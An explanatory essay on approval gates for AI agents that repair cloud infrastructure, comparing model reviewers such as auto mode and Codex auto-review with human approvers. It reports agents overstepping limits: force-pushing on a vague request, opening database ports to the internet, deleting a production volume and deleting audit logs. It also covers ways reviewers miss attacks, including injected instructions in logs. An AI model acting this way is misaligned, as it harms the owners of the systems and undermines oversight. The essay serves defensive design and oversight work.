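The 0.4% figure probably wouldn't hold for cloud repairs. It comes from everyday calls by Anthropic's staff, whereas the reviewer's default list of blocked actions includes production deployments, grants of cloud permissions and changes to shared infrastructure. Adding the narrow rule to `sg-database` changes shared infrastructure, so auto mode might well block the correct repair until the engineer specifically asked for it.

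OpenAI built a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, which normally works in a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to files and the network. The reviewer judges only requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of a set of synthetic overeager actions. This rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 83%, because the two companies used different actions and OpenAI's were invented.

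### Mistaking a vague request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly believed that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took a user's "Clean up the PR" as consent to force-push, which overwrites the history of the code on the server. It also treated a person's approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

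A reviewer could make the same error with the port 5432 request. The engineer wrote, "The shop can't reach its database. Please fix it." The reviewer could see that 0.0.0.0/0 exposes a database port to the internet and still allow the rule because the engineer wanted the connection back. If the engineer had approved a narrow rule for `sg-database` ten minutes earlier, the reviewer might treat that as another reason to allow this one. But the engineer would have agreed only to a goal and one narrow change, without mentioning access from the internet.

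A stricter reviewer would check whether the user named the detail that makes the action dangerous. Anthropic now documents this as the intended behaviour. A message such as "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block unless it also names the branch, and an approval normally covers one action. By that standard, "you can change the firewall" wouldn't permit the wide rule, while "open port 5432 on `sg-database` to 0.0.0.0/0" might. The documentation doesn't include an error rate for this behaviour.

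Codex avoids some of the guesswork. According to OpenAI, a user who disagrees with a refusal can pick the refused action from a list and approve one retry of exactly that action. The reviewer still checks the retry, and its input includes the user's approval.

Consent is harder to trace when one agent gives work to another. A coordinating agent might tell a repair agent to open port 5432 to every address. A reviewer watching only the repair agent would see what looks like the user's instruction. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the second agent starts, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the user asked for.

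Even clear consent doesn't show that the engineer has the authority to open production ports, so the approval service still has to check that.

### What the reviewer can and can't see

Auto mode partly addresses AWS's objection to classifiers that read untrusted content, because its reviewer doesn't receive tool results. A false log entry containing an instruction to open the port never reaches the reviewer directly. A separate program scans what the agent reads and warns the agent about text that looks like an attempt to take control of it.

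But AWS also advises that fixed rules make the final decision, whereas in auto mode the model makes it for any action the rules leave open. A company can follow this advice more closely by adding a rule that requires a person to approve `aws ec2 authorize-security-group-ingress`, since auto mode still shows that prompt. Such a rule matches the command as written, so the company still needs to limit the agent's credentials. OpenAI's *Auto-review* likewise warns that its reviewer is not a "deterministic security guarantee" and should complement a sandbox and company policy.

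Withholding tool results also hides useful facts from the reviewer. The reviewer sees `sg-database` in the command, but not the listing that shows which databases the group protects. If the agent has confused the test group with the production one, the reviewer can't tell from the command. Claude Code lets a company's program add a note for the reviewer when a tool returns a result. For instance, when the agent lists the group's rules, the program could add that the group protects the live orders database. The program should get this information from the cloud account, not the log, or it would pass untrusted text to the reviewer again.

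An experiment in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the value of such facts. A program called Caper runs each shell command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what changed and shows the record to a model reviewer. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the copy. On 682 coding tasks with a built-in danger, 14.8% ended in harm under auto mode and 10.0% when Caper replaced auto mode's reviewer. On tasks that hid the harm inside a tool that the command called, the rate fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

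The record also reduced false alarms. In Wu and colleagues' own tests, a reviewer that read the whole conversation but had no record of effects blocked 61.8% of harmless commands, but only 1.0% when it had the record. This agrees with the earlier experiment in which people approved fewer unsafe requests once the screen showed the consequence.

The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so these figures don't measure Anthropic's product as sold. A company also can't rehearse a firewall change in the same way. Caper cuts off the network during the trial run because it can't undo effects outside the copy, and a call to AWS takes effect entirely outside it. The nearest equivalent, which Wu and colleagues didn't test, is to compute who could reach the database after the change and give the reviewer the answer.

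Ambiguous instructions are another weakness. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous infrastructure requests and found a miss rate far above 17%, a gap it attributes to the different workload. "Please fix it" is also ambiguous, so the higher rate may be the better guide to the port 5432 case, though a test built from hard cases overstates how often a reviewer fails in ordinary use.

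A model can also give a different answer when asked the same question again. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested what five systems that guard agents' tool calls, including auto mode, would allow. It asked them about calls that a task didn't need, whether or not an agent had proposed them. The systems left very different amounts of unneeded access open. The measured amount also depended on which model made the decisions, and it changed when the researchers repeated the same questions. A reviewer that refuses the wide rule once may therefore allow it another time.

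### Models and people on the same commands

Auto mode's 17% can't be compared directly with the 40% of overreach that people let through in Yan's experiment. Yan's participants judged descriptions of everyday actions, while Anthropic's reviewer judged real tool calls that someone had already noticed were wrong. The model-review group in Yan's experiment doesn't show how a model compares with people either, because people made the final decisions in that group.

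In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison in which human testers and auto mode judged the same commands. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
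|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A second check by a person would have added little here. The testers refused six (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands the model missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so a company shouldn't multiply the two miss rates as if they were independent.

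Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the testers had little reason to be careful. They worked in an environment made for the study, with no project of their own to lose, and nobody had told them to look for dangerous commands. They also tired, refusing about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. An on-call engineer who gets two requests a night, each with the computed facts beside it, works under very different conditions.

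Evidence from real use also favors auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and because a model graded the harm.

In a test Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with the checks switched off, so the agents resisted nearly all the attempts themselves and left very few for the reviewer to catch. In a separate exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the reviewer missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

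Even after publishing these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In March it wrote that auto mode was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" on such systems. This advice is consistent with the August study, which compared the model with people who were mostly approving requests with little scrutiny. Nobody appears to have compared the model with engineers who know the system and check each command against the facts.

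## Which operations should wait for a person?

An operation should wait for a person when a mistake could do serious harm and the approver can judge something that a rule can't. Reading a log does no harm, so it needn't wait. Opening port 5432 to the whole internet is dangerous, but a fixed rule can recognise it every time, so a company can refuse it automatically. A request to let a supplier's servers reach the orders database should wait, because approving it wrongly is dangerous, it is sometimes right to approve, and only someone who knows about the contract can tell.

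### Four tests

A company can sort operations by how hard each one is to reverse, how much it could affect if it went wrong, how rare it is, and whether judging if it is right requires facts that no rule includes.

| | Hard to reverse? | Large blast radius? | Rare? | Depends on unrecorded facts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network change | The rule is easy to delete, but a leak is permanent | From six servers to the whole internet | Common for a new application, rare for a link to another company | Often, such as whether a partner still needs access |
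| Role grant | Easy to revoke, but its holder may already have used it | Everything the role can reach | Usually rare in production | Often, such as what the holder's job requires |
| Deletion | Yes, unless a working backup or a delay exists | Every application that uses the data | Common for test data, rare for production data | Often, such as whether anyone still needs the data |
| Restart | Usually not, though work in memory is lost | Small for one copy of ten, large for the only database | Common | Sometimes, such as whether a migration is running |

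Whether an operation can be reversed depends on its consequences as well as the setting it changed. An administrator can revoke a role in seconds, but an agent that held it for a minute may have created another credential that still works. A company can also make an operation easier to reverse. Railway did this by delaying deletions for 48 hours, which reduced the need to scrutinize them beforehand.

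Blast radius depends more on the target than on the command. It can also build up across operations. Huang and Zhou (2026) point out in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* that actions that are safe individually may be dangerous together. Restarting one copy of the shop's website is harmless, but restarting all ten at once takes the shop offline, so the gate has to count recent operations. AWS recommends combining the type of operation and its target with signals such as frequency, time of day and recent anomalies.

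Rare operations suit human approval because reviewing them takes little of the approver's time and the company has too few past cases to show that the agent gets them right. But rarity alone is a poor reason to require approval, since some rare operations, such as reading an unusual log file, do no harm.

The last test determines whether asking a person adds anything, provided that the service asks someone who knows the facts.

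A company shouldn't decide whether an operation waits for a person only by counting how many tests it meets. Whether a restart is right may depend on unrecorded facts, but if a wrong one wastes only a few seconds, the agent can go ahead and report it afterwards. Deleting a production database meets all four tests, yet some companies forbid it outright instead of asking a person to approve it.

### Refuse, allow, then ask

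Huang and Zhou propose checking every action in this order:

1. Refuse it if it matches a rule against dangerous actions.
2. Otherwise, run it if it matches a rule for low-risk actions.
3. Otherwise, ask a person.

Suppose an engineer has added a permission for the agent to change any security group during an outage. This permission covers the wide rule for port 5432, but the company also bans opening database ports to the internet. The ban comes first, so the port stays closed.

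The order keeps the bans in force, but an "allow" rule that is too broad still lets operations run without a person's approval, as with Microsoft's agent for Azure. A company can prevent this by listing operations that always need approval, such as role grants in production, and checking that list before the "allow" rules.

This scheme sends unfamiliar operations to a person, whereas Podala Narasimha's sample policy refuses any call it doesn't recognise. Asking a person keeps the agent useful when someone adds a new tool, but the approver then has to judge a kind of request that nobody has considered. For production systems, it is probably safer to refuse unfamiliar operations until someone has written a rule for them.

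Huang and Zhou also warn that categories can be too broad or too specific. If "change a security group" is a single category, the company has to treat the narrow repair and the wide one alike, but if every group and port has its own rule, someone has to maintain hundreds of rules.

### Different rules for test and production systems

A mistake in a test system usually does less harm than the same mistake in production. Podala Narasimha therefore bases an agent's freedom on both the kind of operation and the environment.

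| Kind of operation | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read) | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Propose (open a pull request, make a dry run) | Runs | Runs | Runs, and a person reviews and merges the pull request |
| Act (change something) | Runs | Runs with a notification | Waits for approval |
| Destroy (delete) | Waits for approval | Waits for approval | Refused |

He recommends building a "propose" tool for every "act" tool, so that most repairs can go through a pull request. This moves the person's work to a later, usually calmer moment.

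The table works only if the environments are separate. The agent at PocketOS was able to delete a production volume during a staging task because its token worked in both environments. The table lets restarts run in development, but the paper's own sample policy refuses them because it has no rule that permits restarts outside production.

Refusing production deletions may seem too strict when a person could approve the correct ones. But approvers miss some mistakes, and an engineer can still do the deletion by hand. With *p*, *d* and *L* as in the earlier formula for the cost of review, refusing is cheaper than asking when

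$$h < p(1-d)L$$

where *h* is the extra cost of doing the work by hand. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 proposed deletions is wrong and the approver stops 60% of those. If a wrong deletion costs $1,000,000, asking still leaves an expected loss of $400 per request, which is more than the $50 or so of an engineer's time. For a test database worth $5,000, the remaining loss is only $2, so asking is better. These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that the engineer deletes the right thing. An engineer who pastes in the agent's command without checking it gains nothing from the refusal.

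### What government security agencies ask for

In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US agency for cyber security, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency (NSA), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies in Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), asks organisations to do the following:

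- Let system designers or operators, and never the agent, decide which actions need approval.
- Prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without a person's prior approval.
- Require human review where mistakes are costly, for example for system resets, network egress (traffic leaving the network) and the deletion of critical records.
- Hold any request to delete logs or audit records until a person approves it.
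- Classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

The first item rules out giving the agent an "ask a person" tool and letting the agent decide when to use it, because an overeager agent would not ask when it was most confident.

Log deletion is a separate item. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an employee outside the IT group asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent's permissions allow both, so it deletes the logs that an investigator would need.

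The agencies accept approval by several agents for moderate-stakes operations, but want a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. This seems a sensible use of model reviewers, which are fast but sometimes wrongly classify a vague request as consent.

The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this would rule out repairing a production database, even with approval, and would make the advice on high-stakes actions mostly unnecessary. However, the guidance also recommends increasing an agent's independence in stages, and a July statement by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes lower-risk uses as a starting point. A company could reasonably start by letting agents read logs and work on test systems, then let them repair production systems with approval. The guidance sets no numerical thresholds,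 so each company must decide what counts as high impact.

### A day of 1,000 calls

The approvers' workload depends heavily on which operations are held. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 calls a day. The numbers and review times below are invented, though 15 seconds is close to the median time in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues when people saw only a short description.

| Calls | Number | Time to review each | What the rules do |
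|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 900 | 15 seconds | Allow |
| Changes to development systems | 40 | 1 minute | Allow |
| Pull requests for production | 25 | 1 minute | Allow |
| Restarts of one copy of a production service that has several | 20 | 1 minute | Allow |
| Production deletions | 3 | 1 minute | Refuse |
| Attempts to open a database port to the internet | 2 | 1 minute | Refuse |
| Other production changes, such as role grants | 10 | 5 minutes | Ask |

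The company could hold every call, every write, or only the calls that the rules leave undecided.

| What waits for a person | Requests | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| Every call | 1,000 | 365 minutes |
| Every write | 100 | 140 minutes |
| The undecided remainder | 10 | 50 minutes |

Holding every call for approval takes up most of one engineer's working day, and more than half of that time is spent on reads. If all the requests arrived within eight hours, one would come every 29 seconds. If only the calls that aren't reads are held, the engineer has five minutes for each difficult decision.

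The 50 minutes doesn't include reading the 25 pull requests, which colleagues must do whichever option the company chooses. If engineers do the three refused deletions by hand, at ten minutes each, the total rises to 80 minutes. Approval requests may also arrive together, and six during an outage would take half an hour to review while the shop is offline.

Sixty changes a day, the 40 in development and the 20 restarts, now take effect without prior review. If 1 in 200 of them is wrong, the company will see about two mistakes a week. That rate is acceptable when a mistake means a failed restart of one copy, but it would not be acceptable for role grants. The company should check a sample of the allowed changes afterwards and return a kind of operation to the approvers if its mistakes cause serious harm.

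### Should repeated approval become permission?

Suppose an agent has asked 40 times to restart one copy of the shop's checkout service, and engineers have approved every request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that a system can learn from this history and start approving the restart automatically. Engineers would then no longer have to answer a request that seems to waste their time.

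Salerno and colleagues object that the engineers may have been tired rather than satisfied. Their objection matters more for adding firewall rules, where a mistaken grant could expose the database, than for restarting one copy, where a mistaken grant would do little harm.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, a paper on controlling agents, makes the idea of learning from approvals more precise. In the design that *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes, a kind of action becomes automatic only after *N* approvals in a row, and a single refusal resets the count to zero. If a share *p* of requests is wrong and the approver refuses all of those, the expected number of requests before the agent reaches *N* in a row is

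$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p(1-p)^N}$$

The paper's examples come to 202 approvals for changes to documentation and 965 for changes to business logic, which correspond to runs of 29 and 149 correct requests in a row. At 95% confidence, a run of 29 shows that no more than about 10% of requests are wrong, and a run of 149 lowers that limit to 2%. An agent that got only 0.5% of its requests wrong would qualify sooner, needing about 220 requests on average to reach 149 in a row. Even then, an operation that comes up twice a month would take years to qualify, and the paper concludes that companies can't responsibly automate rare actions this way.

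The calculation assumes that approvers refuse every wrong request. The next table gives the chance that an agent that is wrong 10% of the time gets its first 29 requests approved when approvers approve some of the wrong ones.

| Share of wrong requests that the approver refuses | Chance of 29 approvals in a row |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 0% | 100% |

So an agent gains permission to act alone sooner when people review its requests less carefully. A tired approver would probably give that permission to an agent that makes a mistake in one in ten requests.

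A company therefore needs other evidence before it promotes an action. Jarmak would compare approval rates with how often people modify the agent's proposals and how the operations turn out. If approvals and rollbacks rise together, the agent shouldn't get more authority. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing approvers with planted mistakes. It also notes that when approval is only a formality, the agent is already more autonomous than the company's policy states.

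AWS accepts standing grants for routine work but would limit each one to a specific command, set of parameters or resource. It advises against ever issuing a grant that covers all future operations of one type. It also wants grants to be revocable and to leave a record. For the riskiest operations, it would either rule out standing grants or have a person reconfirm them at set intervals.

For the checkout service, a suitable grant might let the agent restart one copy at a time, at most twice an hour, for the next 30 days. A grant for every command in `kubectl`, the tool that controls Kubernetes, would be too broad because it would include deletions. Grants should also exclude commands that run script files, because the script's contents can change. The company should end a grant when it changes the agent's model, because the earlier results came from a different model.

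### When the repair is urgent

During an outage, the time an approver takes to answer has a price. If *w* is the wait in minutes and *k* the cost of each minute offline, the earlier condition for worthwhile review becomes roughly

$$p \times d \times L > c + wk$$

Suppose the shop loses $200 a minute and an approver needs ten minutes to answer, so waiting costs $2,000. If 1 in 50 restarts is wrong, a wrong restart costs $5,000 and the approver stops 60% of the wrong ones, review saves only $60 on average, so the agent should restart the service immediately. For a change that opens the database to new addresses, suppose 1 in 20 is wrong and a leak costs $1,000,000. Review saves $30,000 on average if the approver again stops 60% of the wrong changes, so the shop should stay offline for the ten minutes it takes to get an answer.

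A company can also approve some operations in advance. For responses to cyber attacks, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* (2026) recommends automated actions that are "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible". The narrow repair for port 5432 could meet that description. The company could let the agent admit `sg-application` for one hour, after which a program would remove the rule unless an engineer had confirmed it. The shop would be back online within seconds, and only its own six servers would gain access.

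### Undoing a change instead of asking first

Some researchers would replace approval with automatic rollback, which restores the earlier state if a change makes things worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a group of AI agents that finds and repairs cloud faults without human approval. They argue that people can hardly keep up with the number of failures in large clouds. STRATUS handles each repair as follows:

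1. It records the state of the system.
2. One agent carries out the repair, in at most 20 commands, while the other agents may only read.
3. The system measures how severe the fault is now. If the severity is no higher than before, the repair stays.
4. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last one, and the system can try a different repair.

The severity of a state *s* is a weighted sum:

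$$\mu(s) = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L$$

Here *A* is the number of alerts, *V* the number of broken service guarantees and *L* the number of unhealthy machines. In one of the paper's examples, severity is 15 before a software upgrade, rises to 22 while the service is down and ends at 11, so the upgrade stays in place. If the new version is faulty, severity ends at 30, and the undo agent restores the state from before the upgrade.

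STRATUS applies the reversibility test without involving a person. It refuses any command it can't reverse, or replaces it with one it can undo, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues report that STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents on two sets of test problems, AIOpsLab and ITBench. They credit much of this improvement to undoing failed repairs and trying again. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3, all long out of date, so newer models might need fewer attempts. The benchmarks measure successful repairs, not how much harm the system would do in a company's live cloud. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research in the field, nevertheless recommends rollback for agents, citing STRATUS. It also recommends checking each action against the live system.

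The method would fail for port 5432 because the formula doesn't include who can reach the database. The wide rule brings the shop back and clears the alerts, so severity falls and the rule stays. An excessive role grant would also stay, since it need not raise any alert. Rollback suits restarts, upgrades and changes in the number of running copies, where the harm shows up quickly in the measurements and ends when the old state returns.

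Undoing a change can cause new problems. STRATUS lets only one of its agents make changes at a time, but that rule doesn't bind an engineer working on the same outage, so a rollback could erase the engineer's repair. According to *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), researchers also haven't yet studied how to undo a task whose changes span different systems, such as files, a database and an outside service. Where a system keeps no earlier version to restore, the paper proposes a compensating action, such as a refund for a mistaken payment.

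An agent that is good at repairs may still be unable to recover when one goes wrong halfway. *UndoBench* (2026) therefore tests the two abilities separately, with 36 ordinary tasks and 36 faults that occur during a task. Before letting an agent repair firewalls without approval, a company could interrupt a trial repair between two commands and check whether the agent restores the original rules.
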